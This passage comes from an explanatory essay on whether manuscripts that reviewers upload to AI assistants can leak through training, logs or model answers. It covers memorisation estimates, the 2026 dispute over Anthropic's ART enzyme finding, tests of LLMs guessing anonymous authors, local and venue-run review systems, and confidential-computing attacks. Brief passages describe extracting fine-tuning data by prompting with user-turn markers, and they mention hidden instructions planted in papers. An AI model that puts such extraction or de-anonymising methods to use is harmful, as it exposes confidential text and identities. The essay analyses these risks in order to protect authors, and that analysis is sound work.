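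This attack matters because it needs no part of the target text, but it has serious limits as a way to steal a submission. The attacker cannot ask for a particular paper and must control the markers, which commercial services do not normally allow. The data also consisted of curated exercises, many of which resemble each other. However, the researchers recovered users' questions as well as answers, including questions from reinforcement learning, which fits badly with the survey's conclusion about that stage. The two findings may differ because one is based on similar meaning and the other on wording. Developers also increasingly include such data in earlier stages of training, where the model has to predict every word.

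### The chain from upload to leak

For a submission to reach a stranger through a model's weights, six things have to happen in order.

| Condition | What decides it | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider stores the chat | The retention terms of the account | The reviewer or the institution, by choosing an account that does not store prompts |
| The provider may train on it | The kind of account, its settings and any feedback the reviewer gives | The reviewer or the institution |
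| The provider selects it for a training run | The provider's own filters | The provider |
| The model memorizes part of it | The number of copies, the size of the model and the stage of training | The provider, in part |
| Someone prompts for that part | What that person already knows | The provider, if its filters block the output |
| This happens before the authors publish | The dates of the model's release and of publication | The authors, by posting a preprint |

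The probability of a leak by this route is the product of six probabilities, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. An institutional account whose contract forbids training makes the second probability, and therefore the product, zero, as long as the provider keeps to the contract. Outsiders have no figures for the third, because providers do not publish the share of permitted chats that they use for training.

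Only the fourth has any measurements. A submission of 10,000 tokens, about 7,500 words, gives 100 sequences when cut into the 100-token pieces used in the standard test. Lemley and Cooper cite estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, so the model would memorize between 0.1 and 10 of the 100. They warn that these are averages from particular models, datasets and ways of testing, and should not be used as a general rate.

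A submission that appears once in the data should be near the bottom of the range. At 0.1%, one submission in ten would have a single memorized sequence, and the other nine would have none. Even for Wikipedia, whose text other websites copy freely, OLMo 2 32B reproduced only 0.74% of passages exactly in the matched comparison above, which would be fewer than one sequence in 100.

Even ten memorized sequences, the top of the range, would not give a competitor the paper. Each would yield 50 tokens, or about 37 words, for a total of about 375 words from different places in the manuscript. The competitor would also need the 50 tokens before each sequence to extract it. Judging by the overlap results, the memorized pieces would more often be standard wording than the new theorem or the key measurement.

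The calculation covers only the wording of a submission. A reviewer's chat may also contain the assistant's own short statement of the result, and a model might reveal an idea without repeating any of the text. Even if the chance of a leak is small for each paper, some papers could still leak, because reviewers handle many thousands of submissions a year. If each upload had a one-in-a-million chance of leaking, 50,000 uploads would have about a 5% chance of producing at least one leak. The one-in-a-million rate is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one.

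### The race with publication

The last condition depends on the time from the reviewer's prompt to the release of a model trained on it, and the time from submission to publication. No one seems to have measured the two together, so a comparison has to rely on examples.

Ma and colleagues give December 2023 as the end of Llama 3's training data. Meta released the 70-billion-weight version in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July, four and seven months later. For ICML 2026, reviewers read papers in February and March, and the conference was in July. With the same delay as Llama 3, a model trained on a chat from February would have come out in June at the earliest, about when the accepted papers became public. A competitor would have had a few weeks at most to extract anything new.

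Journals are usually slower. A paper may take most of a year from submission to publication, and longer if the first journal rejects it, so a model trained on the submission could come out well before the paper does. Providers can also fine-tune an existing model on recent data without repeating the pretraining, which may shorten the delay before release to a few months or less. If a preprint was posted at submission, whether the model or the paper comes out first matters only for material that appears solely in the submitted version.

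Timing protects grant proposals the least. A funded project may publish its results years after the review, and an unfunded proposal may still be unpublished when Anthropic's five-year limit on keeping chats in its training pipelines runs out. But proposals rarely circulate in many copies, so a model is less likely to memorize their wording than the wording of a paper that reviewers at several venues have uploaded.

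### Why later extraction does not incriminate the reviewer

After publication, an author might try to find out whether a reviewer's upload had leaked by checking if an assistant can recite the paper. Success would be weak evidence of a leak. Cooper and colleagues' matched comparison can show that a text, or something very close to it, was in the training data, but not how it got there. Once a paper is public, copies may exist on the publisher's website, a preprint server and the authors' own pages, and in the chats of people who asked an assistant to explain it. An assistant with web search may also have copied the paper from the web rather than recalling it from training.

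A useful test would need a model whose training ended before any version of the paper became public, with web search switched off. Alternatively, the author could test passages that appeared only in the submitted version, such as an experiment she later deleted. In either case, she would have to compare how well the model reproduces the paper's passages with how well it reproduces unseen passages in the same style. Even a clear positive result would not show who uploaded the paper. It could have been any of the reviewers, the editor, a co-author or a student who wanted help with the grammar.

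A negative result would not rule out training on the submission either, because a model may have trained on a text without memorizing it, or memorized it without reproducing it for the prompts the author tried. Other tests try to detect whether a text was in the training data without extracting it. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how models change during training, cites an experiment in which such tests did barely better than guessing on the open Pythia models, partly because most texts appeared about once in their training data. A submission from a single chat would also appear about once.

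Authors could also put a random code in the manuscript and later check whether a model can reproduce it. If a model released before publication did so, that would strongly suggest a breach of confidentiality, unless one of the authors had uploaded the manuscript. But in the experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues, models barely recalled codes that appeared in the user's message, even after dozens of repetitions. If the provider trained only on replies, the model would very probably fail to reproduce the code even if the reviewer had uploaded the paper and the provider had trained on the chat.

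## Whether an assistant can pass on an idea or an author's identity

A competitor can use a result without seeing the paper's wording. A chemist who learns that a nickel catalyst works where everyone else has been trying palladium can run the reaction and write her own paper. Tests of memorization measure how often a model repeats a passage, so a model could score zero on them and still reveal to a stranger that nickel works.

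### Leak or coincidence

An idea leaks when a submission's finding, method or plan reaches someone outside the review without the venue's permission. In an independent discovery, two groups reach the same finding with no information passing between them. Outsiders may not be able to tell the two apart. Independent discoveries are common in science because people in a field read the same papers, search the same databases and notice the same gaps.

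For a model's weights, the difference can be put exactly. Suppose a stranger gives the model a prompt p, and let I be the set of all answers that state the idea in any wording. The probability of getting the idea is the sum of the probabilities of those answers:

P(I | p; θ) = Σ P(y | p; θ), over every answer y in I

A verbatim test checks only the authors' own wording, which is one member of I. The probability of that wording can be negligible while the sum over I is large, because there are very many ways to say that nickel works. Training leaked the idea if P(I | p; θ) is higher than it would be for the same model trained on the same data without the submission. If public facts already point to the idea, a strong model may be likely to suggest it even without the submission, which has then added little.

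Only the provider could compare a model trained with the upload to one trained without it, and training a large commercial model twice would cost far too much. A cheaper method is to put the question many times to an older model, whose training ended before the upload, and to a newer one. But the newer model may do better simply because it is more capable. Nobody seems to have tried either method with unpublished research. The nearest evidence is that the Hubble models improved on some test questions after a single exposure.

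### The Copenhagen dispute

The best-known accusation of this kind, from autumn 2026, concerns a scientist's own use of an assistant. No reviewer was involved.

On 23 September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had taken 21 hours to find a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The company wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its scientists had given "only high-level direction". The system, which Anthropic calls ART, has three parts: a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene beside it, and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats that resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Earlier studies had described the reverse transcriptase, so Anthropic bases its claim to novelty on the repeats and the partner gene. Nobody yet knows what the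 system does.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team gave the agents one brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents found about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read. One agent found ART during a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye", then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature.

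Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times also ran the article, as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022. The team had not published its findings, but it regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with Claude. Mestre said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year, and worried that Anthropic had used the information to train later models.

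Hunt (2026) covered the story for CNN on 8 October in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre told CNN that he had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. "It is essentially the same finding," he said. He did not allege that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, and said he could not demonstrate it. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on much more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

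Anthropic said it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre decided to stop using Claude anyway, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Anthropic's scientists posted their paper on the preprint server bioRxiv on 11 October. Five days later, Recul noted that nobody outside could yet compare the paper with Mestre's unpublished work.

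### What could explain the match

Four explanations are plausible, and some of them could be true together.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic trained Claude on Mestre's chats | His account allowed training, and the chats appear in the model's training data | Mestre has the settings, Anthropic the data |
| Anthropic's scientists saw the chats | An access log shows that someone opened them before the search | Anthropic |
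| Both groups searched the same public DNA data | Full transcripts show the agents finding the pattern in the sequences, and a model trained before the chats finds it too | Anthropic |
| Both groups built on the same earlier research | Published papers, or the scientists' instructions to the agents, point towards these enzymes | Anyone can read the papers; Anthropic has the instructions |

Anthropic's denial goes further than its consumer terms, which permit training on some chats. Both can be accurate if the company had not used that permission for Claude Mythos 5, the model that ran the search, but Anthropic did not explain this in its statement. Neither Mestre's plan nor his training setting is public. If the team knew of the repeats by the summer of 2025, some of its chats probably come from before that autumn, when Anthropic needed a user's agreement to train on them. Any chat written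 after Mythos 5's training data ends could not have affected its weights.

There is no evidence that the biology team saw the chats. The brief covered a family of enzymes, which is broader than one would expect if the team were acting on a tip. A log of who opened Mestre's account data could settle whether it saw them, if Anthropic let an outsider examine the log.

Two searches of the same public data are a better explanation than training on Mestre's notes. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems", which suggests that other groups had separately reached at least part of the finding. In the Anthropic paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues cite session transcripts as evidence that Claude recognised the repeats by examining the DNA directly.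 They attribute this to internal signals in the model that respond to repeated DNA in general. A model that can spot repeats does not need the notes. The transcripts can't entirely rule out training on them, though, because a model that had learned from the notes might look more closely at the right stretch of DNA without writing down why.

Shared knowledge probably helped too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a somewhat similar system, and said Claude had found ART "mostly, though not entirely". The Anthropic paper describes a second phase in which its authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. This fits the explanation Mestre prefers.

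How much the match proves depends on how easily it could have happened by chance. In odds form, Bayes' rule says:

odds of a leak after the match = odds before × P(match | leak) / P(match | no leak)

Suppose the agents would have found the pattern one time in five without a leak. Even if a leak guaranteed a match, finding one would raise the odds of a leak only fivefold. Someone who initially put the chance of a leak at one in a thousand should then put it at about one in two hundred. These numbers are illustrative, but Anthropic could estimate the one in five by rerunning the search with a model trained before the chats.

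Mestre's dated drafts could show that he found the pattern first, but not how the agents found it, unless Anthropic's paper repeated something arbitrary from the drafts, such as a mistake or an odd choice of boundary for the repeats. An author whose reviewer had uploaded her paper would have even less information than Mestre, because she could not tell the provider which account to check.

### Reviewers who took ideas

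Human reviewers used submissions for their own work long before AI assistants existed. In 1978 Helena Wachslicht-Rodbard, a young researcher at NIH, sent the *New England Journal of Medicine* a paper on how insulin binds to cells in people with anorexia. Philip Felig, a professor at Yale, reviewed it and recommended rejection. He had passed it to a junior colleague, Vijay Soman, who copied passages into a paper he and Felig wrote on the same subject. Wachslicht-Rodbard's supervisor was asked to review that paper and gave it to her, and she recognised her own sentences.

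In 1984 Steven Gillis of Immunex, a biotechnology company, reviewed a manuscript for *Nature* that contained the genetic sequence of interleukin-1, an immune signalling molecule. Cistron, a rival company with rights to the work, later sued, alleging that Immunex's patent applications contained the sequence from the manuscript, including its errors. Immunex denied wrongdoing and paid $21 million to settle in 1996. In 2016 Michael Dansinger of Tufts Medical Center published an open letter in *Annals of Internal Medicine* to a reviewer who had taken his team's rejected manuscript and published it as his own, with an invented group of patients.

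Copied text or data exposed all three cases. A reviewer who takes only the idea and redoes the experiments leaves no such trace, so the known cases must be a small part of the total. Surveys help little because they count suspicions. In 2008, David Resnik and colleagues surveyed researchers at a US government health institute about their experience of journal review. About 62% reported incompetent reviews, and far fewer thought a reviewer had used their ideas without permission.

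On this evidence, authors have more reason to worry about the reviewer than the assistant. A reviewer knows the field, can see at once which result matters and may be working on the same problem. For an idea to leak through a model's weights, someone has to ask a question that draws it out, and usually has to recognise it as new and correct among the model's other suggestions. No one has documented an idea leaking this way.

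Assistants also make it easier for a dishonest reviewer to act on a stolen idea. Taking over another group's plan used to take months, but Anthropic's agents finished their search in under a day. A reviewer in a mainly computational field could now test a competitor's idea before the review is due. Restricting how the provider uses the chat would not prevent this.

### Guessing who wrote the paper

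An assistant might also undermine double-blind review by telling the reviewer who wrote the paper. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tested whether language models could identify authors from a title and abstract alone. They collected more than 12,000 papers published in 2024 and 2025, and chose models that had finished training earlier, according to their documentation. For each paper, the model ranked five candidates, one of them a real author (normally the last listed on the paper), and rated its confidence in each.

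Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, ranked the real author first among five candidates 42% of the time when the other four worked on related topics. Meta's Llama 3 70B did so about 40% of the time. Twenty graduate researchers, who each judged five machine-learning papers, ranked the real author first 11% of the time.

The human participants' score of 11 out of 100 is odd, because random guessing would average 20 and rarely score that low. The participants may have favoured well-known names, or converting their confidence scores into rankings may have lowered their result. It is therefore fairer to say that the model did about twice as well as chance than to cite the nearly fourfold advantage over people that Gloire and Mitra report.

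They also measured how far each guesser could narrow down the candidates. They took the smallest group that together received at least half of the guesser's confidence and checked whether it included the real author. As a baseline, the last column below gives the chance that a randomly chosen group of the same average size would include the real author, which is that average size divided by five.

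| Who guessed, and against which other candidates | Average size of group | Real author in group | Random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate researchers, related experts | 1.94 | 22% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, related experts (Semantic Scholar) | 1.95 | 62% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, related experts (OpenAlex) | 2.78 | 51% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, authors picked at random | 1.82 | 84% | 36% |

The researchers searched two databases of research papers, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, in turn for candidates similar to the real author. The model did very well against people from unrelated fields, because the paper's topic rules most of them out. Against the closest rivals, which came from OpenAlex, it did no better than chance. The study is therefore strong evidence that a model can match a paper to the right part of a field, but much weaker evidence that it can distinguish between researchers who do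 similar work. Success varied somewhat by discipline, at about 66% for medicine and 58% for computer science, and hardly at all with the author's seniority. Combining the two models' answers barely helped.

A real reviewer might do worse than this, because they wouldn't have a list of five names that is certain to include the right one. But they might also do better, because both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a current assistant with web search could find a preprint or a conference talk with nearly the same title.

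A reviewer who sends an abstract to an AI provider discloses the abstract, but if the assistant names the authors, the name goes only to someone who already has the paper. The guess damages the blinding, which contracts and retention limits don't protect. A model running on the reviewer's own laptop can guess too. Many double-blind venues already tell reviewers not to look for the authors, and a venue could apply the same rule to asking an assistant.

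Authors could use an assistant in the same way to guess who wrote an anonymous report, and a correct guess would reveal a confidential name. Repeated requests for citations to one laboratory already hint at the reviewer's identity, and an assistant familiar with the field could compare the report's objections with the published views of five possible reviewers. Gloire and Mitra did not test this, but their results against close rivals suggest that such guesses would often be wrong. An author who believed a wrong guess could hold a grudge against someone who had never seen the paper.

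## What local models and venue-run systems solve

Reviewers can avoid much of the risk by running a model on a computer that no AI company controls, because a provider cannot store or train on a submission it never receives. Venues can avoid some of the risk by choosing the AI system themselves.

Running a model locally helps keep a submission confidential only if no part of it leaves hardware that the reviewer or the reviewer's institution controls. This includes the PDF and anything software makes from it, such as extracted text, search queries and the model's answers.

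### Set-ups that only look local

A model with open weights does not always run locally. A reviewer who uses Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, through a company's website or API sends the paper to that company. Any hosting firm can offer such a model on its own terms. Criminals stole transcripts of Notion users' chats from Fireworks, one such firm.

Programs on the reviewer's own computer can also send text elsewhere. In September 2025, Ollama, a popular program for running downloaded models, added large models that run on the company's servers, and users start them in much the same way as local ones. If a chat program has web search, the model writes queries for a search engine, and a query that combines a submission's method with its result discloses both. Some programs also send usage or crash reports to their makers. These usually omit the prompt, but a crash report may contain whatever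 was in memory.

A reviewer can test whether a program runs its model locally by disconnecting the computer from the network once the model has downloaded. If the assistant still answers, the model is running on that machine. Deleting the chat before reconnecting is safer, because the program could send data later.

A university server that runs an open-weight model meets the definition even if it logs every prompt, but the server's administrators can read the copies in the log. In a small laboratory, the administrator may be a doctoral student in the same field as the authors, and therefore more likely to be a rival than anyone at OpenAI. COPE's rule against involving anyone else in a review also applies to that student.

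Running a model on a laptop doesn't keep everything on that laptop if the chat program saves conversations in a folder that syncs to the cloud. Syncing the conversations adds little risk to the manuscript if the PDF is already in a synced folder, but it also sends the cloud company the reviewer's questions and draft criticisms.

NIH has a chatbot for its staff, *ChIRP*, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o in a part of Microsoft's cloud that NIH manages. NIH says that no data leaks out of it, and lets staff enter unpublished data and draft manuscripts. ChIRP isn't fully local, because the hardware belongs to Microsoft, so it depends on a contract, as a university's ChatGPT licence does. NIH evidently considers such a contract good enough for its own unpublished research.

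Long, Burdekin and colleagues describe a system that seems to be local. They installed an open-source language model on their own equipment to tag the abstracts of grant applications with standard medical terms, which helps staff find suitable reviewers. They list "No risk of data transmission" among its features. Tagging abstracts is easier than criticising a proposal, so a small model may be enough.

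### Risks that remain on the reviewer's own machine

When a reviewer runs a model locally, the paper can't leak through an AI provider. No company has a log that a court could demand or a criminal could steal, no feedback button sends the chat to the provider, and the reviewer's use of the model can't add the paper to a commercial model's training data.

A reviewer who uses a local model still has copies to destroy. Local chat programs usually save conversations until the user deletes them, and programs that answer questions about PDFs may also keep a searchable index. ICMJE's instruction to destroy copies after the review applies to all of these. The reviewer can delete them directly, whereas a ChatGPT user has to rely on OpenAI to delete its copies.

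Someone can also steal the computer. In 2008 a thief took an NIH researcher's laptop that held unencrypted medical data on about 2,500 patients in a study. Encrypting the disk keeps a thief from reading the files if the laptop is off when stolen, and current laptops make this easy.

Servers are riskier because people reach them over a network. A researcher who wants to use the office workstation from home may open it to the whole internet by mistake. In April 2025 the security firm UpGuard reported finding about 400 exposed servers running llama.cpp, a widely used program for local models. Of these, 117 were revealing users' prompts. UpGuard's examples were role-playing chats, but a manuscript would have been just as visible. A provider with a professional security team is unlikely to make this mistake, so replacing a provider under a strict institutional contract with a badly configured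 server could increase the risk of a leak.

Running the model locally does nothing about hidden instructions in a paper, guesses at the authors' names or reviewers who steal ideas.

Fine-tuning a local model on a journal's past reviews, perhaps to teach it the house style, creates another risk because the weights would then encode some of that confidential text. Anyone who received the weights could probe the model for the text without a company's filters or limits on the number of attempts. They could also prompt it with the markers that open a user's turn, which Barbero and colleagues used to extract fine-tuning data. A journal that trains on confidential reviews should therefore guard the weights as carefully as the reviews.

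Maximilian Idahl and Zahra Ahmadi avoided this problem by training OpenReviewer, an open model for writing reviews, on 79,000 reviews that conferences had already published.

### Rules that still forbid it

The case for a local model is strongest when a rule is based on the risk of sending text to a third party. NIFA, the US Department of Agriculture's research-funding agency, bans generative AI in peer review because it cannot protect information "disclosed to a third-party generative AI system", according to Markin (2025), writing in a magazine for research administrators. A model running on the reviewer's own laptop avoids that disclosure.

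As soon as NIH announced its ban on AI in peer review in June 2023, several scientists wrote on its blog that some models work offline and do not violate confidentiality (Kaiser 2023, *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review*, Science). NIH replied that it expected to "provide additional guidance" in a "rapidly evolving area". Markin notes that some observers expected the ban not to last for this reason.

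In a May 2026 reminder to researchers, NIH (2026) said that it still prohibits reviewers from using generative AI for their critiques, and it made no exception for offline models. The claim that offline models are acceptable came from people commenting on NIH's blog and is not the agency's position, but it still circulates. Hall repeats it without a source in a talk in *Understanding the role of AI in Peer Review*, on a slide among others about NIH policy.

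NIH's rule on uploading and sharing content covers only "online" tools, but its rule against using AI for critiques also covers models run offline.

Besides secrecy, NIH officials worried that AI would homogenise reviewers' thinking and that using its text might amount to plagiarism. Neither concern depends on where the model runs. Jake Michaelson, a psychiatric geneticist at the University of Iowa, told Science that the ban was a "technophobic retreat". He thought reviewers could use AI to check for anything they had overlooked or to soften comments that sounded petty.

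Other venues also forbid AI wherever it runs. According to PLOS, Science bars generative AI from peer review altogether, while PLOS and Wiley let reviewers use it to translate or edit their own comments. ICML had two policies in 2026. The stricter one banned language models from reviewing entirely, and the more permissive one accepted self-hosted models but did not let reviewers ask them for a paper's strengths and weaknesses.

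NSF's rule is harder to apply to local models because it forbids "uploading" to "non-approved" tools. Copying a proposal into a program on one's own laptop is arguably not uploading, and it doesn't raise NSF's stated concern that the agency cannot protect information held by a third party. But NSF has not approved the program, so a cautious reviewer would ask NSF before using it.

### Memory, speed and quality

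A model's weights have to fit in the computer's memory:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

Developers commonly release model weights at 16 bits each. Users can round them to 4 bits, which cuts the memory they need to a quarter and usually lowers accuracy slightly.

| Weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware for the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
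| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | An expensive laptop or a workstation |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | A server, usually with several data-centre chips |

The paper also takes up memory. As the model reads, it stores a set of numbers for every token so that it does not have to recompute them for each new word. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and stores two lists of 1,024 numbers per layer for each token. At 2 bytes per number, that makes

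80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

An 8,000-token paper needs about 2.6 GB of memory on top of the model's weights. A submission with a long appendix and the authors' code could reach 100,000 tokens and need about 33 GB, nearly as much as the weights at 4 bits. Newer models often store less per token, but a reviewer whose computer barely holds the weights may still have to leave out the appendix.

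Memory speed also limits how fast a local model can write, because the computer has to read all the weights from memory for every token. A laptop that reads 100 GB a second could write fewer than three tokens a second with a 35 GB model, so a 1,000-word summary would take nearly eight minutes. Many of the largest models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which makes them faster for their size but does not reduce the memory they need.

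The best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones in quality. But general benchmark scores may not predict how well a model finds the flaw in a proof.

Few reviewers could run a leading open-weight model at home. Kimi K2, released in 2025, had a trillion weights. Models that fit on a laptop are much weaker, so most reviewers have to choose between running one of those and using a stronger model on a server that their university pays for.

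The strongest closed models have become very good at reviewing. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by carefully chosen, well-paid academics on 124 draft papers. The judges were another AI model and, for a sample, former journal editors. Without knowing which reviews were which, they preferred Claude's on every criterion. Claude also made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. In one of the study's two set-ups, Claude had only the manuscript and the reviewers' guidelines, with no web access. A reviewer could run a local model the same way.

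Tests of small models on reviewing give much weaker support for running models locally. Idahl and Ahmadi tested OpenReviewer, a model with 8 billion weights, on 400 papers. Its ratings were closer to those of human reviewers than the ratings of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which tended to be too generous. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 are now old, and a model can match the usual spread of human ratings without finding the right faults.

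Better software can make up some of the difference. A team at AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, planted 783 errors in published papers. A single prompt asking for a review caught 43% of them, while a series of prompts for particular kinds of error caught 64%. A reviewer could run a similar series on a local model overnight, though the AAAI system also searched the web.

### Systems run by the venue

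The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) built a system that added one AI review to the human reviews of all 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 conference. The AI reviews were clearly labeled and gave no scores, and people made every decision. King and Worthington call it the largest deployment to date.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that converted each PDF to text with an open model called olmOCR. OpenAI's GPT-5 then examined the paper in five stages, wrote a draft review, criticised the draft and revised it. The system sent the paper again at each step, so OpenAI received every submission at least eight times. The whole run took less than a day.

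Under ordinary API terms, OpenAI would have kept at least eight logged copies of each paper for up to 30 days. AAAI had a zero data retention agreement, so OpenAI held the papers only in temporary memory. AAAI argues in its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) that the arrangement did not breach its ethics code, which forbids "unjustified disclosure of information", because the provider guaranteed to keep the papers private, not to train on them, and to use them only to produce the reviews.

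The agreement did not cover everything. The FAQ says manuscripts "are stored only on OpenReview", the conference's submission platform, but the organisers also saved logs and reports from every stage to audit the system. Whoever holds these records can presumably read detailed accounts of the claims and weaknesses of thousands of papers, including rejected ones that may still be unpublished.

One stage also searched the web for related work. To find the closest earlier papers, the model had to describe what was new in the submission, so some queries probably contained part of the idea. Biswas and colleagues told the model to cite only published work, but that instruction didn't restrict what it put in its queries. AAAI could have avoided sending these queries out by searching a copy of the literature on its own servers, though it would have missed recent papers.

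The FAQ also says that OpenAI's model would receive only an anonymous PDF. Checks after the run found that several papers revealed their authors through acknowledgments or links, so the model had received some names, though the zero-retention agreement covered those too.

OpenAI supplied the service free as a conference sponsor. This is awkward because some authors at an AI conference work for OpenAI's competitors, and they had to accept that their unpublished research would pass through its servers. The organisers estimated the cost at under $1 a paper, or less than $23,000 in total, so a large conference could afford to pay for a provider of its choice instead of relying on a sponsor.

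Other organisations besides AAAI run their own systems. *Beyond Final Decisions* (2026) cites an experiment with AI-assisted reviewing at NeurIPS in 2026. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), NSF has AI systems that its reviewers may use for specific purposes, which partly clarifies what "approved" means in NSF's rule. Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing software, reports in its blog post *ARPA-H Will Let LLMs Read Your IGoR Proposal* that ARPA-H, a US agency for ambitious health research, intends to use secure language models in its initial review of proposals to one programme.

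Publishers have also been moving toward AI tools built into their own platforms. IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025) recommends adding AI tools to the software reviewers already use, with editors monitoring them, partly to stop reviewers from uploading manuscripts elsewhere. The development blog of the Alignment journal, a planned AI safety journal, says publishers tend to favour "integrated, auditable, in-platform AI" over consumer chatbots. Frontiers, an open-access publisher, has for years used its own software, AIRA, to check submissions for problems such as plagiarism and manipulated images.

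A venue can also limit what its system reads. On the editors' panel that Yan and colleagues report, Jun Yan said the *Journal of Data Science* had tested AI agents on the code and data of papers already waiting for publication, to see whether the results could be reproduced. If that material leaked, the authors would lose only weeks of priority. Yan also described a formatting checker that authors could run before submitting, so the check would not require them to share a confidential manuscript.

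### What changes when the venue chooses

Lan Wang, another member of the panel, thought that a secure system run by a journal or publisher would change the confidentiality analysis. It does, because the venue decides who may see a submission. If AAAI sends a paper to OpenAI under a contract, OpenAI is AAAI's processor, like the company that hosts its email, and the reviewer has not disclosed the paper to anyone.

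The venue still owes authors fair notice, and AAAI gave it well. AAAI (2025) announced the programme in May 2025 and promised that nobody would use the papers to train language models. The review process began in August, so authors who objected could submit elsewhere.

With a venue-run system, authors rely on the venue to protect their paper instead of on each reviewer. Reviewers who choose their own tools must each use the right account, turn off training, avoid the feedback buttons and delete the chat. In a venue-run system, one team negotiates the contract and sets the controls, and authors can ask what the controls are. Authors still can't enforce the contract with the provider themselves, and must rely on the venue to have read it carefully.

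A flaw in a venue's system could expose thousands of papers, as the bugs in HotCRP and OpenReview showed, while a reviewer's careless upload exposes only one. A leak from a central system is easier to notice, though, and the venue would know whom to warn.

Some ICML reviewers have proposed that the conference provide one vetted model and log how reviewers use it. The log would let organisers see whether a reviewer had asked the model to write the whole review, and might discourage reviewers from asking how to reproduce a paper's method. But it would also record reviewers' private thoughts about papers next to their names. The venue would have to keep the log for some time for it to be useful, which means giving up zero data retention, at least on its own servers. It could limit the harm by restricting who can open the log and deleting it soon after the decisions.

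Local models and venue-run systems don't stop a reviewer from also using a personal chatbot. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the AAAI trial does not address reviewers' own use of AI. A reviewer who finds the official tool slow or restrictive may still use a better one.

### Confidential computing

A venue that uses a company's servers normally has to trust the company not to read the papers. Confidential computing reduces the need for that trust by processing data in hardware that prevents its operator from reading the data. The processor encrypts a program's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. Intel and AMD build this into some server processors, and Nvidia into some of the graphics chips that run large language models.

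The user also needs proof that the distant machine works this way, and a procedure called remote attestation supplies it. The user's software sends the machine a random number, r. The chip computes a fingerprint, h, of the software it has loaded. The protected program creates a pair of encryption keys, keeps the private one and hands over the public one, K. The chip then signs all three values with a secret key that the manufacturer can vouch for:

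signature = Sign(chip's secret key; h, r, K)

The user's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and checks that h, the hash of the server's program, matches a program that somebody has inspected. It also checks the random number, to make sure the answer isn't a recording of an old one. The software encrypts the paper with the public key K and sends it only if all three checks pass. The company that owns the server cannot decrypt the paper, because the private key exists only in the protected memory.

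Attestation proves which program is running, but that program could still write the paper to an ordinary log. Somebody therefore has to read the code and confirm that it produces the fingerprint h. If the provider keeps its code secret, outsiders learn only that the program has not changed. Web search sends queries outside the protected memory, so it exposes them just as it does with a local model.

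Physical access is a more serious weakness. In October 2025 academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device costing less than $1,000 recorded the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys that Intel's chips use for attestation, which an attacker can use to make an unprotected machine look protected. Intel and AMD say they do not promise that their products will prevent such attacks. But a cloud company always has physical access to its own servers. Confidential computing is therefore good protection against a curious employee or a hacker working remotely, but weaker against a company determined to read the papers.

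Encryption also leaves the size and timing of messages visible. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers used an attack they named Whisper Leak to show that someone watching a chatbot's encrypted traffic could often tell whether a conversation was about a chosen topic. Such an attack might reveal that a reviewer was reading about a particular theorem, but it would not reveal the theorem itself. Providers can make the attack harder by padding messages to hide their length.

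With confidential computing, the paper leaves the reviewer's hardware in encrypted form, so the method is not strictly local. It is debatable whether sending the paper this way counts as disclosure. A company that cannot decrypt a file has hardly received its content, but Elsevier's ban on third-party systems would probably still apply. *Operations Research* allows certain privacy-preserving AI techniques, which might include this one.

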